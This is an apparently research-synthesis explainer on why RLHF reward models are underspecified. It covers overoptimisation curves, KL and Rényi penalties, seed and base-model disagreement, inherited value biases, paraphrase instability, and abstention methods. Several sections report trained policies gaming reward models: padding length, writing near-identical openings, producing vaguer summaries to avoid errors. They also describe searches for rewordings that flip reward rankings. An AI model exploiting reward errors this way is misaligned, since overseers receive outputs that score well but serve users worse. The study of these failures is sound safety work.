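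Researchers call the resulting loss regret, meaning the difference in true value between the best available policy and the one that training produced. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, the regret of best-of-n grows at least in proportion to ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. For example, suppose a bad answer is 1.5 points worse than the rest and appears once in 1,000 samples on average, and the reward model overrates it by just enough to rank it first. The root-mean-square error is only about 0.05. But the bad answer appears in 63% of batches of 1,000, and best-of-1,000 picks it each time, so the average loss is 0.95 points.

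*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) accordingly gives an upper bound on this regret that grows with the reward model's largest error rather than its average error. The paper also tests a softer version, which picks among the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. This can reduce the damage when the reward model is weak.

Other bounds separate the reward model's error on its training data from how far the policy departs from that data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) multiplies the error by an amplification factor, which rises when the policy favours answers that are rare in the data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a similar result and notes that its coverage factor can be arbitrarily large even when the error is bounded.

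Such factors can grow quickly, as in the length example. If a developer knows only the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, the average error after training could be up to 7 times as large when mean length moves by two standard deviations, and about 270,000 times as large when it moves by five. These are worst cases, and an error that is the same everywhere wouldn't grow at all. But if the policy writes answers that the data could never have contained, the factor is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

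### How far apart two trained policies can be

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the policy trained on a reward model with the policy the true reward would have produced. For each answer, the ratio of the first policy's probability to the second's is proportional to exp(error / β), where the error is the reward model's score minus the true reward. Halving β squares this factor.

They also bound the difference in true value between policies trained on any two reward models r and s:

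difference in true value ≤ C × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square difference between r and s)

The reference policy's answers determine both the standard deviation and the root-mean-square difference. If all scores lie between −B and B, the constant C is at most exp(2B/β)/β. For scores between −1 and 1, this limit is 7.4 when β is 1 and about 110,000 when β is 0.2. With the larger limit, the bound does not rule out that reward models differing by a hundredth of a point on typical answers could produce policies of very different value.

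The right-hand side can be large even when two models agree on the recorded pairs. The weights (0, 1) and (2, −1) give identical gaps in every recorded pair, but their scores on the reference policy's answers differ by 2.8 points in root mean square. A developer can measure that difference without labels by scoring the same answers with both models.

The paper also shows how to estimate the result of training in advance. The developer samples answers from the reference policy, weights each by exp(r/β), and takes the weighted average of the quantity of interest. In the paper's two tasks, about 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough. The estimate is least accurate when training would move the policy far from the reference. In the length example with weights (0, 1), the longest of 1,000 answers is usually a little over three standard deviations above average, so no weighting can give the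 correct mean, which is five standard deviations above average.

Their theorem on ensembles covers a policy trained on the average score of n reward models. If the models are independent draws from the same training process, the policy's true value approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the models the process could produce. The bound on the difference is proportional to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. A large ensemble solves the problem if that overall average matches the true reward, but adding models doesn't remove errors that the models share.

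In the running example, training from small random weights gives final weights of (0.5, 0.5) on average. Training a policy on the average of a large ensemble would therefore reliably increase mean length by 2.5 standard deviations, whatever the annotators think of length. Averaging makes the result reproducible but discards the disagreement between members, which other methods use as a penalty. The theorem is the paper's only evidence on ensembles, since no policy was trained on an ensemble in its experiments.

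### Overoptimisation curves

Overoptimisation occurs when further training against a reward model raises its score but lowers the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for human labels. They replaced annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train other reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and tracked the gold reward, which rose and later fell.

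With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and p and q for constants fitted to the data, these formulas describe the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d × (p − q × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (p − q × log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller q, so their gold reward fell more slowly.

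A small change to the running example gives the best-of-n formula exactly. Suppose that length is truly worth 0.4 × length − 0.1 × length², so extra length helps up to two standard deviations above average and then does harm. If the answers in every recorded pair lie half a unit either side of the average length, length still contributes a gap of exactly 0.4. The weights (0.6, 0.4) therefore still fit the comparisons perfectly. Now vary β:

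| β | Change in mean length | Score gained from length | True value gained from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | +2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | +4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.08 | +5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Counting only the divergence due to length, the true gain is about d × (0.57 − 0.2d). The weights are right near the average length, and the harm comes from assuming that they hold at every length.

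Gao and colleagues explain their results in a similar way. If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would raise the gold reward less than the scores suggest, but would never lower it. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike the training data. They too use length as an example, having seen trained policies in other experiments write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

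The reward models learned from pairs of answers that the initial policy generated, so the data included few unusual answers but didn't systematically leave out any kind. The experiment also can't measure the difference between labels and intended values, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference policy, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

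More data delays the peak, but the delay grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. In their tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold reward followed the predicted curve closely, though growth in proportion to log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models.

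They advise setting K at about log M or somewhat less, because a larger K risks overoptimisation. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats. The 12.5-nat changes in the length example are just below that, but 300,000 pairs in which accuracy and length always rise together don't show which change is right. The theory guarantees a gain close to the limit only for well-chosen pairs, so log M is better treated as a maximum for K.

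A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test set can train a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then trained story-writing policies on the judges' verdicts. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with a gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained on the quick judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

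The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. When a different language model compared a sample of the stories, it preferred those from the quick judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, close to even. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a quick judge's best-rated policy began with the same line. An annotator who compares two stories at a time has no way to object to an opening that nearly all the stories share.

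### What the penalty protects against

The penalty protects against some errors because a rare answer needs a large reward advantage to become common. The policy switches to the one-in-a-million bad answer when the reward model overrates it by more than β × log(1,000,000). This threshold is 2.8 points when β is 0.2 and 13.8 points when β is 1. With β at 1, the 4-point error would lead the policy to give the bad answer about once in 18,000 responses.

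But the penalty doesn't distinguish changes the data supports from changes the data leaves open. With weights of (0.6, 0.4) and β at 0.2, accuracy rises by three standard deviations and length by two. Doubling β halves both increases. The weights set the ratio between them, so the developer can't use β to reduce the unsupported change without reducing the supported one by the same proportion.

Experiments also suggest that the penalty mostly controls how far the policy moves. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold reward depended only on that distance, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues found that the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold rating. It peaked at 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest penalty over the same part of training. Their policies may not have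 moved far enough for the weak penalty to do harm, and a strong penalty also holds back real improvement.

Even a small KL divergence from the reference policy can be unsafe when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the chance of the reference policy scoring above t is 1/t². A new policy could behave the same way except that, once in 100,000 attempts, it writes an answer that scores above a million. This would raise the average score by at least 10 points with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats, although nearly all of the answers would be no better than before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

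Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. They tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. But errors on open comparisons may not be independent of true value. In the running example, every error is normally distributed and therefore light-tailed, yet training on the weights (0, 1) when the intended weights are (2, −1) lowers the true value at every β.

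*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making a very rare answer much likelier. The change in the heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats, but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 4.6 nats. In the paper's experiments with heavy-tailed scores, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty but was more stable under the Rényi penalty. For the normally distributed lengths in the running example, the order-2 divergence is twice the KL divergence. It is 25 nats for a shift of five standard deviations, whether towards longer or shorter answers.

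## How reward models trained on the same data differ

In the running example, training determines a + b but leaves a − b at its starting value. A model that starts at (0.5, 0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and a model that starts at (0.1, 0.5) ends at (0.3, 0.7). They fit the comparisons equally well, but the first gives a short accurate answer a 60% chance of beating a long inaccurate one, and the second gives it a 40% chance. With β at 0.2, a policy trained on the first model would write answers 1.5 standard deviations longer than before, compared with 3.5 for a policy trained on the second.

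A real reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which has already learned a great many associations from text. If the example is any guide, that starting point should decide much of what the comparisons leave open. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ in four respects:

- **Fine-tuning seed:** the random numbers used while fitting the comparisons, which set the starting weights of the new scoring layer.
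- **Data order:** the sequence in which training presents the comparisons.
- **Pretraining seed:** the random numbers used to train the underlying language model in the first place.
- **Base model:** the language model the developer chose to build on, with its own design, training text and recipe.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the effect of pretraining seeds from that of fine-tuning seeds. In this early work, they pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes that are small by today's standards: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, the five copies differed only in their seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of web text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, producing 25 reward models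 per task and size.

Two of the tasks used preference data, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers. On both tasks, the 25 models of each size had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness. A developer looking only at accuracy would have had little reason to choose one model over another of the same size.

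The models often chose different answers, however, when they had to pick the best of 16 written by the same policy. This table gives the share of prompts on which two reward models picked the same one:

| Parameters | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
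| 770 million | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on more than half of the prompts at every size, even though they learned from the same comparisons and the same kind of text. Two models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time. Fine-tuning seeds also affected agreement, especially in the larger models. On summaries, sharing a pretraining seed raised agreement by 25 points at the smallest size but only 17 points at the largest. Three sizes are too few to tell whether this gain would keep shrinking in models hundreds of times larger.

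Picking different answers matters only if the answers differ in quality, so the scores are more informative than the picks. The largest models gave a random summary an average score of 0.67. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its pick an average of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed gave that pick 2.63, and models with other pretraining seeds gave it 2.35. The improvement over a random summary was therefore about three-quarters as large when scored by models with other pretraining seeds. The rest came from features that the selecting model rewarded more than those models did. Scoring the pick only with models that shared the selecting model's pretraining would have hidden more than half of this shortfall.

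Agreement between the reward models fell further during policy training, especially when the penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. The researchers measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them. As training went on, the policy moved towards summaries whose quality was less clearly determined by the preference data.

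### What ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues then combined reward models into ensembles of five. The median or minimum of several scores is meaningless if each model adds a different value of the free constant C(x) to its scores for a prompt, so they added a small penalty to the training loss that pushed the two scores in each pair to sum to about zero. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as more cautious methods, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

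To measure the gain, they used each ensemble to choose the best of 64 summaries. A larger reward model then compared the choice with an ordinary summary from the same policy:

| What chose the summary (3 billion parameters) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds, averaged | 90.0% |

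On helpfulness, with 32 answers to choose from, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. The researchers therefore had a separate language model, PaLM 2, judge the results too. It also rated single reward models significantly worse on both tasks. It rated pretraining ensembles significantly better than the alternatives on summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble on helpfulness.

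Ensembles made more difference when the researchers trained a policy. With the weakest penalty, the summaries received these average scores from the larger reward model:

| Parameters in each reward model | One reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

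At the smallest size, even the pretraining ensemble only reduced the damage. A penalty ten times stronger gave a score of about −0.4 in all three cases, so training harder against these reward models made the summaries worse. At the largest size, the two kinds of ensemble did equally well with averaged scores, but the pretraining ensemble led by about 0.2 with the median.

### Habits that the members shared

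Averaging reward models did not remove some of the habits that policies learned from them. The researchers trained policies on 770-million-parameter reward models and on ensembles of them, then compared the policies' outputs with the preference data. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of answers were lists. After training, about half were lists under the ensemble and under three of its five members. Summaries and the passages they copied from the original post both roughly doubled in length. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, training on any of the members led to shorter, vaguer summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

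The growth in length had some basis in the data, because annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries. The reward models extended this preference to lengths that annotators had never judged. Lists are harder to explain, because they made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it therefore won about as often as it lost. The comparisons gave no overall reason to reward lists, unless lists accompanied something else that annotators liked.

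Pretraining is an obvious possible cause, but this experiment can't confirm it because all five pretraining runs used the same design and drew on the same collection of web text. Changing the seed could not reveal a tendency that every model learned from that collection. Detecting one would require comparing different base models.

### Seeds and data order in newer models

Like the early experiment, later ones found that reward models differ when only the fine-tuning seed changes. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), the scores of ten identically trained reward models differed by more than constant offsets. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds and tested it on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Overall scores varied by only about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores in one category varied by 0.072. The paper concludes that a reward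 model's ability to distinguish subtly different answers depends heavily on its starting weights.

That conclusion may overstate the effect of the starting weights, because each seed also shuffled the comparisons into a different order. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained language models on political material with three seeds, which changed the order of the examples, the starting weights of the trainable part and the sampling during reinforcement learning. With all three seeds, training amplified an imbalance in the material, although individual answers could differ. When the data leans one way, the seed therefore seems to affect individual answers more than the overall direction.

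None of these experiments varies only the order of the comparisons. The closest evidence comes from the small tabular and image networks of Apicella and colleagues, where varying everything together produced about as much disagreement as varying the starting weights alone. It is not known whether this holds for a large reward model, but a developer could find out with little compute by fixing the scoring layer's starting weights and shuffling the data.

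Testing pretraining seeds takes far more compute than testing fine-tuning seeds, because each new seed means training another language model from scratch. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) surveys the sets of models available for such comparisons. One study it cites compares nine models of 70 million parameters, and another project has released repeated runs at 1 billion. These are general language models, not reward models, and they are smaller than the largest T5 copies from 2023. The finding that pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds therefore comes from reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, while many open reward models now have 8 billion or more.

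### What the base model brings

Much more is known about the effect of the base model, since developers have built reward models on several families. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, six based on versions of Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, the group had scored every entry in the models' vocabularies. A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

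To test whether this held beyond one question, the researchers used a word list that psychologists had compiled and validated. It separates words about individual goals (agency), such as "success" and "ability", from words about relationships (communion), such as "family" and "friendship". The researchers scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

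On questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. This suggests that the rankings depended on the question, since a model that simply gave high scores to the word "love" would have ranked it high for both kinds. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

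A second word list, covering five kinds of moral concern, gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher than the other family did as answers to a question about the best thing, and lower as answers to one about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflected a value. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two families differed in the same way on both kinds of question, so those scores may reflect little more than which words a model tends to score highly.

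The split between agency and communion was already present in the language models themselves. Llama gave agency words relatively higher probabilities and Gemma did the same for communion words, both before and after the training that taught them to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also compared the models by running the formula for the best policy backwards. If Llama were the result of training Gemma on some reward, that reward would be

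r(x, y) = β × log(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma) + C(x)

This is the implicit score that DPO uses, applied to two models that were not trained from one another. Because the ratio can be very large for words that both models almost never produce, the researchers weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. For the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" ranked first in the whole shared vocabulary, and "Love" ranked second from last, just above a formatting symbol.

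They repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap mostly grew with size. If the difference came from chance in a single pretraining run, its direction should have varied across sizes. It more likely comes from something each family shares, such as its training text, although they don't identify what. The growth with size also gives no reason to expect larger models to converge, at least on this question.

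The base model also affects how reward models score ordinary answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model or its relatives. The preference data also had an effect, but this bias remained among reward models trained on data from the same source. Developers often build the reward model from the same language model as the policy, so the reward model may favour the way the policy already writes.

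Changing the base model can also change accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained many base models on one small preference dataset and found large differences in performance. A developer would have to exclude the worse reward models from the Rashomon set before treating disagreements among the models as a sign that the data is missing something.

### How far more comparisons closed the gap

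The ten public reward models differed in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama with 3 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, and used the same comparisons and training settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models on agency and communion narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then levelled off without closing.

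The words whose scores changed most show that the comparisons moved the two models towards each other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision".

The researchers then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The gap shrank as comparisons were added and had mostly disappeared at about 100,000. This fits a version of the running example in which one recorded pair in a hundred differs only in length. Two models that started with different values of a − b would then converge, but slowly, because so few comparisons give information about a − b. The result is harder to reconcile with the Skywork run, where comparisons after the first 50,000 or so changed little.

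Two further results suggest that the 100,000 figure is optimistic. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based model. The gap between it and the other two models did not narrow during training on Skywork, and persisted after training on 106,000 comparisons from the second dataset. Since the Qwen-based model learned from the same comparisons and still differed, the agreement between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models is weak evidence that the comparisons determined how strongly they favoured communion.

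The researchers also tested public reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the gap between Llama and Gemma was still large. That group's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the base model's other tendencies.

All of the controlled training used small models and adjusted them through a small set of added weights, which may leave more of the base model intact than full retraining would. One-word answers to abstract questions are also very different from what annotators usually compare. They are useful here partly because of that difference, since they show what a reward model does when the comparisons offer little guidance. It is less clear how strongly the same tendencies affect a long answer to a practical question. The group's earlier work found similar patterns in answers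 of several words, but those are still much shorter than a page of advice.

### Same meaning, different ranking

A single reward model can also reverse its ranking of two answers when one is reworded without changing its meaning. Preference datasets rarely contain the same answer in two wordings, so the comparisons don't force a model to score both alike. If only the meaning matters, one of the two rankings must be wrong.

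*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts in three equivalent wordings. Each prompt asked for a particular style, and the models ranked four answers that differed in style. Among the models that give each answer a score, the most accurate (8 billion parameters) produced the same ranking under all three wordings 58% of the time. The free constant C(x) can't explain the changes, because it shifts all four scores equally. But the test is strict, because four answers make six pairs and a reversal in any one of them counts as a failure. If pairs reversed independently, 58% would mean that about 9% of pairs changed order at least once across the three wordings.

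Large language models that rank all the answers at once were much less stable. One with 235 billion parameters was about as accurate as the 8-billion-parameter model at choosing between pairs, but kept the same ranking only 16% of the time. The problem also affects reward models that score a robot's progress from recordings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes how rewording the goal can change the score for the same recording from failure to success.

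Other tests reword the answers. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to an existing benchmark, from paraphrases and typing errors to added quotation marks. Ten leading reward models all lost accuracy, and some fell below the 50% that guessing would give. Among the seven scoring models, the most accurate on the original benchmark was no longer the best under 18 of the 28 changes.

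One of the changes exposed a flaw in the benchmark. In its mathematics problems, every correct solution put the final result in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. Correctness and format varied together, as accuracy and length do in the running example, so the benchmark couldn't show which one a reward model was using. Swapping the formats lowered reward model accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%.

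*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that paraphrasing every answer with a language model changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but accuracy can stay level while individual rankings change, because some wrong rankings become right. If rewording reversed 6% of rankings at random, a model that was 94% accurate would lose about 5 points, while one that was 65% accurate would lose less than 2. The six models were between 60% and 68% accurate, so a small change in their accuracy is compatible with a fair number of reversals.

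A deliberate search for changes in wording can reverse many of a reward model's correct rankings. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) identified the words that most affected a model's scores and had GPT-4o replace them without changing the meaning, for up to 15 rounds or until the ranking reversed. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, this reversed 41% of the correct rankings made by a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters and 38% of those made by a Qwen-based model with 4 billion. Both models belong to a recent series that scores near the top of public benchmarks.

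The paraphrases weren't always exact, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. In one published example, a serious remark about using alcohol to calm down became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which an annotator might reasonably like less. Still, policy training also selects for whatever raises the score, so rewordings found by search may better predict what a policy will learn than paraphrases written without regard to the score.

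Developers can reduce this instability by training the reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training answer and penalized the squared difference between the two versions' scores. In ordinary conversation, the average loss of accuracy across all the changes fell from 15.3 points to 7.9. The improvement extended to changes the model wasn't trained on, such as typing errors. When the researchers used the new model to choose the best of 64 answers, a language model preferred its choices to those of a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases.

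The penalty excludes reward models that fit the comparisons but depend on wording. It does this by adding an assumption that the comparisons didn't contain, that paraphrases should get similar scores. Accuracy on the original conversations fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The penalty also doesn't determine how to rank answers that differ in meaning. A reward model could score every paraphrase of a long inaccurate answer identically and still rank them all above the short accurate one.

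## When disagreement reveals an open question, and when it does not

If two reward models fit the comparisons equally well but rank a pair of answers in opposite orders, the comparisons alone don't determine which answer should rank higher. A developer who uses disagreement as a warning also needs the comparisons to determine the order of every pair on which the models agree. That is true only under conditions that a small ensemble of neural networks rarely meets.

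### Ambiguity identification

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a research problem they call inductive ambiguity identification. A system should detect when its training data doesn't determine how to classify a new case, and query a person only then. In their version of the tank story, the photographs show Soviet tanks only on sunny days and American tanks only on cloudy ones. The classifier they want would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would query a person about one. They also repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about his laboratory. Different kinds of bugs were put on microscope slides on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

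They review four existing approaches, and each one needs something that is hard to provide:

- **Bayesian classifiers** keep a probability distribution over their own parameters. A classifier with a parameter for how much brightness matters would be unsure about the cloudy Soviet tank, but somebody has to think of including that parameter.
- **Active learning** keeps every hypothesis that explains the labels well and asks for new labels that would rule some of them out. Its guarantees usually require either very simple hypotheses or new cases from a source that was already available in training.
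- **Conformal prediction** gives a set of plausible labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, provided that the old and new cases could equally well have arrived in any order. Taylor and colleagues want a guarantee for settings where even one error could be very costly.
- **"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning** answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree.

Policy training is a bad fit for the second and third. In one of the paper's examples, the Soviets start disguising their tanks after learning about the classifier, so the new photographs depend on what the classifier does. A policy's answers depend on the reward model in the same way.

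Taylor and colleagues also point out that a system can be unsure about a question without containing hypotheses that disagree about it. It could instead hold one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. Exact reasoning with such a distribution is intractable, so the system would need good approximations.

### The unanimity guarantee

KWIK learning relies on a simple argument. If the intended reward is in the Rashomon set, and every member of the set scores answer A above answer B, then the intended reward does too. The argument doesn't require A and B to resemble anything in the preference dataset.

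Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) turn this into a rule in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*. Their system gives an output only if every model that fits the training data gives the same one, and otherwise returns "don't know". No rule with the same assumptions can safely answer more often, because every input that gets "don't know" has at least two outputs that fit the data.

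They used the rule to translate questions about US geography into database queries. After training on 600 questions, the system recovered the full query for 59% of 280 new ones and made no errors, even though real language didn't quite satisfy its assumptions. If the training data contains "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", the system can work out "area of Ohio" by adding the first and third and subtracting the second. When the models are linear, the inputs on which they all agree are exactly the linear combinations of training inputs. The same condition determines which feature differences a preference dataset settles.

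Khani and colleagues prove that two models are enough to check whether all models that fit the data agree, if the second is drawn at random from a region around the first that extends in every direction the data leaves open. If the two give exactly the same output, then with probability 1 all the models do. This doesn't justify using small ensembles of retrained neural networks, because retraining doesn't draw models in that way. The theorem also requires identical outputs, and two reward models can agree on a ranking while giving different gaps in score.

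To preserve the guarantee when noise may have caused a certain number of mistakes in the training data, the system has to keep every model that would fit after that many corrections. This makes the set of models larger, so the system answers less often. With preference data, the tolerance has to be large enough to include the intended reward. A tolerance of 1.92 in total excess loss gives 95% confidence for a + b alone. This rises to about 2,120 when the comparisons determine 4,096 separate combinations of weights and the set has to contain all of the true values at once.

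### The cost of saying "don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced KWIK learning with an example about finding the cheapest route. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three features, and the agent has to learn the weights. It has observed that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must therefore cost 2, but one with features (0, 0, 1) could cost anything. An agent that picks any weights that fit the data might choose (1, 1, 1), keep taking the same route and miss a cheaper one. A KWIK agent detects that the data don't determine the cost of the (0, 0, 1) road, and tries it.

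In the formal version, an adversary chooses the questions. The learner must either answer accurately or reply "don't know", in which case it receives the answer, possibly with noise. The number of "don't know" replies must have a limit. Without noise, the limit for a finite list of hypotheses is one less than the number of hypotheses, because each such reply eliminates at least one. For a weighted sum of d features, the limit is d, so it is two in the running example of accuracy and length. The recorded pairs already give a + b, and one exact measurement of the gap between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one would be enough to determine a and b separately.

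The limits are much higher in harder cases. The basic algorithm needs 738 judgements to learn how often people prefer A to B in just one pair, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a weighted sum with noisy answers, Li and colleagues' limit grows with the cube of the number of features. For rules that require several of n conditions to hold at once, a KWIK learner may have to reply "don't know" exponentially many times in n, whereas a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most n + 1 mistakes.

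All of this assumes that one of the hypotheses is correct. Li and colleagues left the case where none is correct as an open problem. Taylor and colleagues cite a later version of the framework that partly handles this case, but it may need exponentially many labels even for weighted sums.

### Learning with abstention on arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow a few errors and get a guarantee for inputs that an adversary chooses after seeing the trained classifier. The adversary can find one mistake and repeat it thousands of times, much as a policy can learn to write the same overrated answer to every prompt. No classifier can withstand this if it has to answer everything. Their method, Rejectron, may decline to answer, and it sees the test inputs, without labels, before it decides which ones to decline:

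1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Search for another classifier that matches h on all the training data but contradicts it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search.
4. Stop when no such classifier contradicts h on more than a small share ε of the test inputs.

The proof resembles the unanimity argument. The true rule also matches h on the training data, so the search could find it. If h still answered more than a share ε of the test inputs wrongly, the true rule would differ from h on those inputs, and the search would not have stopped. The method also never declines a training input, so it rarely declines new inputs of the same kind.

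Both the error rate and the rate of these unnecessary refusals are at most about √(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. A reward model that is a weighted sum of 4,096 features has a d of 4,096. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing that both rates are below 10% for such a model requires about 21 million noise-free comparisons and as many unlabelled test pairs. These are worst-case numbers, and real data may require fewer. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the square root in general.

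If even the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee that both rates are below √(η/8), which is 10% when η is 8%. Random mistakes by annotators are easier to handle as long as the better answer still usually wins, but the number of extra training examples the method needs then grows with the square of n. There is also no useful limit on how many unfamiliar inputs the method declines, and it may decline all of them if the test inputs have nothing in common with the training inputs.

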